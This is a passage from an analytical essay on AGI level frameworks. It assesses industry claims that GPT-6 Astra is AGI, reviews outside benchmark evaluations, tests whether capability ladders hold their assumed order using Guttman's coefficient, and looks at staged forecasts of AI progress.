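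Researchers know least about the abilities that Burnell and colleagues found hardest to test. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) examined the benchmarks that developers published with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and found too few tests of abilities such as metacognition, cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning and social reasoning. Developers improve what they measure, so Mineault and colleagues think these gaps help explain why the models are uneven.

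Lasting learning is probably Astra's weakest ability on this list. In Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), Hassabis describes the models of that February as "kind of frozen" once developers release them, and he thinks this and their uneven abilities must be fixed before AGI. Astra appeared seven months later, and a model can keep notes on what it has done, but notes are a limited substitute for acquiring a skill.

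Tests made from AI failures can't settle this question either. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, each tried on leading models and kept only if none answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). Kelly and colleagues similarly looked for easy questions on which a failure would be surprising. Such tests help find weaknesses, but a low score doesn't mean that a model fails at a similar share of all tasks.

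The evidence supports calling GPT-6 Astra an Emerging AGI that is Competent or better at some tasks. Under the floor rule, its weakness at lasting learning would probably keep it at Emerging. If a level requires that performance on only a bare majority of tasks, it could well be Competent AGI or even higher. Showing that would require measuring its percentile among humans on a broad set of tasks, and the published comparisons cover only a few.

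### People are uneven too

A brilliant surgeon may be bad at remembering names and unable to read a map, but few people would doubt that she has general intelligence. Requiring a machine to be good at everything therefore seems to hold it to a standard that people don't meet.

This objection is strong against the lowest-score rule. Few people would beat the median on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly high, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten, again assuming bell curves. So a floor at the median would exclude most of the people it is supposed to represent. A floor at the 10th percentile, combined with a higher standard on most abilities, would be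 fairer and would still exclude a system with almost no lasting memory.

The objection is weaker as a defence of today's models, because their weaknesses form an unfamiliar pattern. Morris and colleagues allow for ordinary human unevenness by comparing a system with groups of people instead of individuals. A system counts as smooth if it has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as the group. The pattern matters because people use it to predict what others can do. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly count the mugs on a table, but an AI model that can prove the theorem may miscount the mugs.

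Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a bridge to show why averages mislead people who can't see where a system is weak. The bridge has alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, and longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. The average they experience is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

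A walker who can tolerate an average span of 6 metres would wrongly trust the engineer's figure. Adding more supports shortens every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans similarly argues that larger models can make fewer mistakes overall and remain just as uneven. The argument rests on a theoretical model that applies best to users who bring tasks of every kind. Users who learn where the weak spots are can avoid them, as an accountant might by using an AI model to draft letters but not to add up columns.

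People also tend to notice their weaknesses and work around them. Mineault and colleagues give the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D and starts working harder. They also asked AI models to build a web application for practising chess endings. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often included impossible positions, even though a chess library already in the program could have detected them. A novice programmer might have struggled with the code but would have checked that the program worked.

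A developer can sometimes supply the missing ability from outside, for example by adding a step that checks every chess position. People get similar help from calculators, colleagues and calendars, so it would be unfair to disqualify a system for needing it. But the help works only for weaknesses that someone has already found, which is a good reason to publish the whole profile. A report could describe the system with ten abilities as "Competent on eight of ten abilities, Expert on five, with a lowest score at the 20th percentile", and name the weakest ability and the harness.

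## What levels have AI developers claimed to reach, and do the claims hold up?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached AGI. He didn't place Astra on OpenAI's five-level scale or any other. Since 2024, people at AI companies have given level numbers when claiming fairly modest progress, but not when claiming AGI. The table lists their main claims and denials, including two claims by the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that trained Astra.

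| Date | Speaker | Claim | Scale or definition | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI's leaders | At Level 1 and close to Level 2 | OpenAI's ladder | A demonstration to staff |
| September 2024 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | The o1 model had reached Level 2 | OpenAI's ladder | Test results, including a comparison with people who hold doctorates |
| Late 2024 | Zhipu AI | Its phone agent, AutoGLM, was a step towards L3 | Zhipu's ladder | The product itself |
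| September 2025 | Eddie Wu, Alibaba | AI in general was in the second of three stages | Alibaba's stages | No test |
| December 2025 | Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | No existing system was a minimal AGI | The cognitive tasks that people can typically do | Poor learning over time and unreliable reasoning about images |
| February 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "I don't think we're there yet" | AI that rivals human intelligence | Uneven abilities and no learning after release |
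| March 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "I think we've achieved AGI" | AI that can build a company worth $1 billion | The popularity of AI agents |
| August 2026 | Mark Chen, OpenAI | About 80% of the way to AGI | None stated | An internal estimate |
| 3 September 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | "For me personally, I do think we're there" | None stated | Astra's test results and its skill with ordinary software |
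| 6 September 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "AGI has arrived" | None stated | Astra, and the number of chips that trained it |
| September 2026 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google | AGI arrived with language models | Generality alone | Models could do things they had no direct training for |

### Claims that named a level

At a staff meeting in July 2024, OpenAI's leaders demonstrated a research project based on GPT-4. The public could not try it, so outsiders had only the company's word for its claim to be "close to Level 2."

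Altman had better support two months later, when he said that o1, a model that uses chain-of-thought reasoning, had reached Level 2. OpenAI had recruited people with doctorates to answer difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and reported that o1 outscored them. This fits Metz's description of Level 2 fairly well, but OpenAI warned that the result didn't mean o1 was better than someone with a doctorate in every respect. The evidence supported Level 2 only for science exam questions, and the ladder's definition has no such limit.

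The Chinese claims were much less likely to be wrong. Zhipu's L3 is about using tools, and almost any agent that can tap buttons on a phone is a step towards it. Wu was describing AI as a whole, so he made no claim about how good Alibaba's own models were.

### What Brockman claimed for Astra

Brockman's claims at the launch briefing on 3 September varied in strength. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes the strongest, a personal opinion: "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Live Science reports that he also predicted people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Nobody can check that prediction yet, and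 it is partly about how people will use the term "AGI".

Brockman conceded that the moment of AGI's arrival was not well defined. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before Astra's launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing". OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but he said it "hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, and that Astra's ability to operate ordinary software could count as the start of the AGI era.

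Brockman may well be right that AGI is arriving in pieces. Levels are designed for that situation, but instead of using them, he gave the whole collection of abilities a single name.

The Stratechery interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in its own parameters or in written notes, as long as it learns and adapts as people would expect of a real AI. Morris and colleagues would agree, since their first principle is to judge capabilities and ignore processes. Brockman's evidence that notes are good enough was that they had gone "unreasonably far", which is an impression from inside the company. Someone still has to test this, and could do so by giving Astra and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for a month and comparing how much each improves.

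Some reports supplied a definition of AGI that Brockman had not given. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quoted OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" alongside his claim. The phrase is of little help because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to impress customers, since it charged two and a half times as much per token for Astra as for the previous model. Yet it was more careful than its president. Its official account on X listed benchmark results at launch without using the term AGI, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

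### Huang's declarations

Huang's March claim relied on an unusual definition from the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked when an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, perhaps in five to 20 years. Huang answered, "I think it's now," but added that Fridman had not said the company must keep its value, Fortune (2026) reported. Huang cited the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026), but popularity doesn't show that an agent can run a business. He conceded that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero, according to R&D World.

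Outsiders can at least look for a billion-dollar company built by an AI, but it is a poor measure of generality. One fashionable app might reach that value for a few weeks, and an AI could build that app while being useless at most other work.

On 6 September, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without mentioning the billion-dollar test. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts this as his third such declaration and quotes the financial analyst Gil Luria, who said that until Astra or a single person using it builds a billion-dollar company, "it's a hypothetical".

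Huang posted that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting a version that said 300,000. The number of chips is evidence of the size and cost of the training run, but it can't show how Astra compares with people, since a badly designed model could use just as many.

Huang also stood to gain. The Next Web notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and that Huang promised 400,000 more chips in the same post. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus as calling the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

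### Disagreement inside Google

Hassabis gave his denial at a summit in New Delhi on 18 February, almost seven months before Astra appeared. Observer reports that he expected AGI in five to eight years and wanted to see "true creativity" first, meaning that a system should find the right scientific questions and hypotheses as well as answer questions that people set. He also thought models needed to get better at long-term planning. He was not judging Astra, but in September, after its launch, Legg called declarations of AGI premature.

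Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, disagrees with both of them. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He argues that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. On this view, AGI is several years old and did not arrive with Astra. Ben Goertzel, whose book popularised the term AGI, has tried Astra and told Musser that it helps him do more work but lacks a creative spark.

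These disagreements don't follow company lines, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. Hassabis has a reason to deny that a competitor has reached AGI, but Agüera y Arcas works for the same company and accepts that AGI already exists, on grounds he set out in 2023. Much of the dispute comes from differing definitions of AGI. A system that could do almost anything a user can put into words but never proposed a good hypothesis would satisfy Agüera y Arcas's definition but not Hassabis's.

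### How outsiders tested the claims

ARC Prize had the best direct evidence about Astra because it ran the model itself. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it learned to solve the games. But Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average than the human baseline when it used the harness with OpenAI's memory features.

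ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI, because its definition of AGI covers *any* skill and the games test only a narrow range. The foundation designs benchmarks to measure the gap between AI and people, so it has an interest in finding that a gap remains. But it had also praised Astra warmly and admitted that its own guess was wrong, so its refusal is hard to dismiss as stubbornness.

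On 10 September, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, compared the public evidence about Astra with decades of proposed tests and frameworks, from Turing's imitation game to Google DeepMind's levels. It concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't account for, the society cited evidence from earlier GPT models because it had none from Astra. It also noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities proposed as parts of general intelligence.

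The available scores are hard to turn into levels. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multistep office work across several applications. That is a good result if the median office worker would complete 30% of the tasks, but a bad one if the median worker would complete 90%.

The AGI Society also distinguished Astra's abilities from those of an internal OpenAI model. OpenAI had announced a proposed proof of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Crediting Astra with the proof would treat the two models as a single system, which nobody has tested.

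Live Science also reports that OpenAI changed several of the published scores after the launch. It temporarily cut Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, from 4.2% to 2.0%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected that OpenAI had rerun tests under slightly different conditions to find the best result. At least one change has an innocent explanation. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft to 99.9% on the live page, and ARC Prize reports both numbers, for different amounts of reasoning. Still, if a developer publishes the highest of several runs, the score reflects the model's best performance, and customers may get something worse.

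The consultancy Forrester accepted the claim of AGI but graded Astra on its own scale. The scale, published in August 2025, has four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. Forrester puts Astra at the first. Publishing the criteria in advance was good practice, but Forrester applied them loosely. It requires self-learning, collaboration and tool-building, yet says that Astra is "just barely" over the threshold for two of them. It also credits Astra with writing software libraries in the run that scored 62.7%, but ARC Prize observed this in a separate harness that let the model run code. Forrester defines "competent" as effective within a specific domain under close supervision, which is a much lower standard than Competent AGI on Google DeepMind's scale. Forrester sells advice on preparing for AGI and offers such advice at the end of its article.

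Real interest rates provide a more indirect test. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that if markets expected AI to raise economic growth by one percentage point, these rates should rise by about one point. Astra had little effect on them. This is weak evidence against the claim, because a system could match people at most cognitive tasks and still raise growth slowly if companies took years to adopt it.

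### The ten-task test

In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They agreed that success would be strong evidence of generality, and divided the tasks by the kind of person who might be able to do them.

| Who might manage them | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film's plot and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
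| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Unlike most developers' claims, the bet has a deadline, a pass mark and a panel, accepted by both men, that will decide the result. The rules allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, so a developer can adapt a system to a task. The developer can't use ten completely separate systems for the tasks. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000, which reflects Brundage's confidence.

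The pass mark is very high for a test of ordinary intelligence, and hardly any person could reach it. A system that did everything in the first two rows would have six points and would still need at least two of the four achievements in the last row. Roytburg describes the list as a concrete version of what a well-educated adult can do, but few such adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester reasonably objects that several tasks look more like superintelligence. Passing would be strong evidence of generality, as the two men agreed, but a system could fail and still meet the definition of AGI used by Morris and colleagues or by Legg.

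Astra's results on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video-game task, but those games are much simpler than the ones most people play. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, but one proposed version of that task requires success on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The unsigned web summary *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that Marcus thinks Astra meets one or two of the ten. The summary is weak evidence of what Marcus thinks, and he has a stake in the bet, so the panel's verdict will be better evidence.

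### What a checkable claim needs

Such arguments could go on indefinitely, because more test results can't settle which definition to use. In June 2026 Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposed a method for judging whether a definition of AGI is fit to decide a public claim. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. *Testability*: competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result.
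2. *Generality*: it requires breadth across very different areas, which someone fixes before seeing the system's results, or success in conditions the system was not prepared for.
3. *Autonomy*: it specifies whether the system must set its own goals or may wait for instructions.
4. *Standard of comparison*: it names the people, or the other standard, that the system must match.
5. *Stability*: the same rule gives comparable results over time, and changes don't apply to results that people already know.

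A sixth, unrated part records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change it. Aguilera Briones does not treat a financial interest as proof that a definition is wrong. A company can be right about its own model, but the public has less reason to rely on the verdict if the company also chose the tasks and declared the result.

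The definition in OpenAI's charter gets "partial" on all five criteria. The autonomy rating is surprising because the charter explicitly requires "highly autonomous systems", yet Aguilera Briones says it leaves its position on autonomy unstated. A better criticism is that the charter doesn't specify how autonomous the systems must be.

Aguilera Briones then applied the method to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on a map of capabilities, the group that includes Google DeepMind's levels. The trial's evidence ends in 2025, so its result doesn't apply to Astra. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and acknowledges that other people need to test the method.

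On these criteria, the strongest features of Google DeepMind's levels are the comparison with skilled adults and the clear separation of autonomy from AGI. Their weakest feature is testability, because nobody has fixed the tasks or the pass mark. The "living benchmark" that Morris and colleagues want could also make grades unstable. If testers keep adding tasks, a model might drop from Competent to Emerging without having changed. Dating each grade and naming the benchmark version would largely solve this. Google DeepMind would also benefit from a high grade for its own models, so there is good reason for someone else to grade them.

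Altman's claim about o1 comes closest to meeting these conditions. He named a level that includes a human comparison, and OpenAI had published a result that roughly matched it, though only for one kind of problem. Huang's March claim had a definition that outsiders could apply, but he didn't identify a company that met it. Brockman offered plenty of evidence but no definition, so a reader could accept all of Astra's scores and still not know whether he was right. Huang's September declaration came with neither a definition nor relevant evidence. Outsiders can't check Chen's 80% figure.

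Legg's denial is easier to refute than most of the claims, because a system could prove him wrong by passing his two-phase test of everyday cognitive tasks. Hassabis's condition is harder to apply, because scientists often disagree for years about whether a new hypothesis is good.

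## Do capabilities arrive in the order the ladders assume?

OpenAI's definitions allow a system to reach a high level without passing the lower ones, but real systems might pass them in order anyway. Anyone who reports only a level number relies on that order. For example, a customer can infer from "Level 4" that a system can converse, reason, act and invent only if systems that can invent can nearly always do the other three.

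On any one task, a system that reaches one of Google DeepMind's percentile levels has by definition reached the lower ones too. For ladders whose steps differ in kind, such as OpenAI's and Zhipu's, we need evidence that capabilities arrive in the assumed order.

### Guttman's test

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman worked out how to check whether a set of questions forms a cumulative scale. Someone who can run a marathon can also run ten kilometres, and someone who can run ten kilometres can run one. A researcher who knows only that a person passed two of these three tests can therefore tell which two. Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility measures how closely real results follow this pattern:

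coefficient = 1 − (out-of-order results ÷ all results)

The number of out-of-order results is the fewest that would have to change for every row to fit the scale. A perfect scale scores 1, and Guttman eventually required at least 0.90.

The systems in this example are invented:

| Invented system | Level 2: Reasoners | Level 3: Agents | Level 4: Innovators | Level 5: Organizations | Out of order |
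|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| C | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 1 |
| D | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0 |

System C can invent but is not a competent agent. Changing either its Level 3 or its Level 4 result would restore the order, so one of its four results is out of order and its coefficient is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For all four systems, the coefficient is 1 − 1/16 ≈ 0.94, so this ladder would pass Guttman's test even though no single level number describes System C correctly.

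The coefficient overstates how well the results fit the assumed order when some steps are very easy or very hard. Every system in the table passes Level 2 and fails Level 5, so those results, half of the total, can't be out of order. If all four systems had System C's results, the coefficient would still be 0.75.

Calculating the coefficient requires results for the same system at every level. Nobody can yet do this for real systems, because the published tests of invention, agents and organisations mostly used different models. The test results can still indicate whether the assumed order is plausible.

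### Invention

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems before his death in 1996, and more than half of those on a website that catalogues them remain unsolved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that uses 68 of these problems, all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, picked ones he considered important and difficult. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

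A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. Each of those three solutions cost more than $300, so the official score depends heavily on the budget. The Lean requirement also makes the test harder. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, about distances between points, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical English and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

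Astra solved two of 68 problems that nobody had solved before. Bloom included only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and solving two of them in about 15 hours each would be extraordinary for a mathematician. Astra can therefore produce new mathematics, though it will probably fail at any given problem of this difficulty.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published what it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. By 29 October, 17 of Bloom's 68 problems had solutions, many of them from this release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

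It is still unclear how many of the manuscripts are correct. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but worries about the rest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty in his own field and found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

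A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct either. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a Cambridge team studied OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations and found that the Lean code does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Anders Hansen, who leads the team, thinks the code does solve the problem, but mathematicians who study the paper may be reading a different proof from the one the computer checked.

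Human experts have closely examined one of the October results, a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which is a weaker version of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Alexander Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof introduces no new concepts, but a definition of invention that excluded it for that reason would exclude many human inventions too. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined existing technologies, including metal casting and the screw press.

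On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed a statement certifying the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude's role clearly meets the wording in OpenAI's document, "AI that can aid in invention". It is harder to say whether Claude meets the stricter wording in Metz's article, which requires the system itself to innovate. Alpöge had worked with it for months, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

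So AI had reached Level 4 in mathematics by late 2026, at least under the looser definition and very probably under the stricter one.

### Agents

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do long office tasks on a real computer. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. According to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, while a partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. For example, an agent that fills in an expense claim perfectly except for the bank account number would get a high partial score, even though the employee would not be reimbursed.

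In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8%. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists higher results since then. Simular's agent, Sai, completed 28.25% in full, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7%, and Astra had a partial score of 72.6%. The companies reported the later results themselves under differing conditions, and Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1. The rise from 20.6% to 41.7% may therefore overstate the improvement.

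*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that the failures the benchmark's creators analysed include losing track of a task's constraints and not verifying the work. A person who can solve an open mathematical problem rarely has trouble following the rules for an expense claim or checking it for mistakes.

Whether these scores put Level 3 after Level 4 depends on the definition of an agent. If an agent is any system that can take actions, as the one-line definition has it, AI passed Level 3 long before 2026. Metz's version requires an agent to work for several days on a user's behalf. A system that fails more than half of its 1.6-hour tasks is not ready for that, yet other systems were already producing new theorems.

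However, the Erdős results are also evidence about agents. Astra worked for about 15 hours on each solution without human help, and it could run programs, delegate work to copies of itself and keep a to-do list. It had to be a capable agent to invent anything, which supports OpenAI's order. The contrast may be between mathematics and office work. In mathematics, Astra can reason, work alone for hours and invent, all in the expected order. Its row in Guttman's table would look disordered only if a tester took the Level 3 result from office software and the Level 4 result from mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility of such a contrast when it imagines models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

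Capabilities might therefore arrive in the expected order more reliably if each field had its own ladder. But a company choosing a system to run its accounts would then have to know which field a "Level 4" rating came from.

The order of Levels 2 and 3 has better support. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison between earlier models and human experts on AI research tasks. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Skill at solving problems came before the ability to sustain long projects.

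### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. This resembles Level 3 in Metz's article, except that OpenAI measures the researcher's time instead of the agent's.

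Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had still needed human intervention. Some of the interventions may have been approvals or changes of mind by the researcher rather than corrections, so the figure doesn't show how often the agents were stuck.

Two days after announcing the intern, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Together, the announcements show that a laboratory can have AI that contributes to a famous problem while its agents still often need help with a day's work. The announcements may concern different models, so they can't prove that one system had passed Level 4 and failed Level 3.

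### Organisations

The evidence on Level 5 is older. Margondai and colleagues summarise a test called TheAgentCompany, which places agents in a simulated software company where they browse the web, write code and message simulated colleagues. The best agents completed about 30% of the 175 tasks without help. The test covers the work of individual employees, but a system that fails most of those tasks is unlikely to be able to run an organisation without human employees.

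Vending-Bench comes closer to testing an organisation, because the model has to run a simple simulated business for a long time. In the original study, every model got stuck in a loop of mistakes in some runs and never recovered. These failures were not clearly related to how much text the model could hold in memory at once, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

*Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had a Claude model run a small, real shop in its San Francisco office, while people restocked the shelves. The model chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave in to requests for discounts and lost money.

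All three tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about Astra or Fable 5.1. Their results fit OpenAI's decision to put organisations last, but any very difficult task could have gone last. A convincing test would give a current system a whole company's budget, customers and suppliers for a year and compare its results with those of experienced managers.

### Does it help to count only dependable, widely used abilities?

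OpenAI could answer that its levels mark when an ability becomes dependable and widely used, not when it first appears. ELIZA held conversations of a sort in the 1960s, but chatbots became everyday products only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Reasoning models followed in 2024, agents spread in 2025 and 2026, and AI began to produce important mathematics in 2026. OpenAI drew up its ladder before most of this happened, and the order has held up well so far as a forecast of OpenAI's products.

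Dependability also seems to support the assumed order, since Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of its office tasks and Astra solved only 3% of its Erdős problems. But those percentages depend on how hard the tasks are. Astra could have had the higher percentage if Bloom had picked easier open problems or if OSWorld 2.0 had consisted of week-long projects.

The required success rate should also differ between the two levels. A mathematician can let a model try a problem a hundred times and keep the one proof that passes a computer check. The 99 failures cost money but do no other harm. An agent that sends invoices can't work that way, because customers will already have received the wrong ones. An AI inventor can be useful at a success rate that would make an agent worthless, so invention may become useful first, even while it remains less dependable.

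Requiring wide use makes a system's level depend on matters that have little to do with ability. OpenAI had not released the model behind its October manuscripts, so that model would have no level under this rule, however inventive it was. Morris and colleagues chose to grade potential instead of deployment to avoid this problem. Grading by use doesn't guarantee that the levels arrive in order either, since driverless taxis reached the public before Level 3 cars.

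At most, this defence explains why OpenAI expected to sell agents before systems that can invent. It gives customers no reason to assume that a given system that can invent is also a reliable agent.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and it feels difficult because people are not very good at it.

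OpenAI's ladder follows the order of a successful human career. A child learns to talk, a student learns to solve problems, an employee carries out projects, and a few people go on to invent things or run large organisations. Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines and vice versa, gives a reason to doubt that machines will find these steps difficult in the same order. This contrast is still visible. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 figure that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, and in the same year AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

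The paradox shouldn't be taken too far. Using office software doesn't require a body, so poor dexterity can't explain the low scores on OSWorld 2.0, although misreading the screen might explain some of them. People also remember the surprising cases and forget the many where humans and machines find the same task easier. For both, writing a birthday message is easier than running a hospital. How difficult tasks are for humans partly predicts the order in which machines learn to do them, but not reliably enough to justify omitting results for the lower levels.

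### Why the order matters for safety

Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system acquires its skills could itself be dangerous. Their example is a system that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning. Such a system might help someone make a poison that a system with the opposite strengths would refuse to discuss or know nothing about, even if both had the same overall level.

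"Levels of AGI" predicts that progress between levels may be uneven, and that a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level much faster. If the ability to learn and retain new skills arrives late, several other abilities could quickly follow, in whatever order the system happens to learn them.

Using OpenAI's order to schedule precautions could cause a similar problem. A laboratory might wait until its agents are dependable before restricting what its models can invent, because it assumes that Level 3 comes first. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that it should test for dangerous inventions much earlier, including in models that are still unreliable at routine tasks such as filing an expense claim.

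## Do levels help or distort forecasts of AI progress?

Shane Legg forecasts AGI in two stages. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he puts the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expects full AGI three to six years after it. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with the 50%, according to CNA. The minimal AGI forecast will provide some evidence in 2028, five years before anyone could check a single forecast of full AGI for 2033. One outcome can't prove a 50% forecast wrong, but if minimal AGI arrives after 2028, his dates for full AGI move back too.

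### What staged forecasts make possible

Stages also help show where two people disagree. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has brought his dates forward several times. In January 2026 he said AGI was five to ten years away. A few months later he said "2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus presents these two estimates as a contradiction in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. By October Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide.

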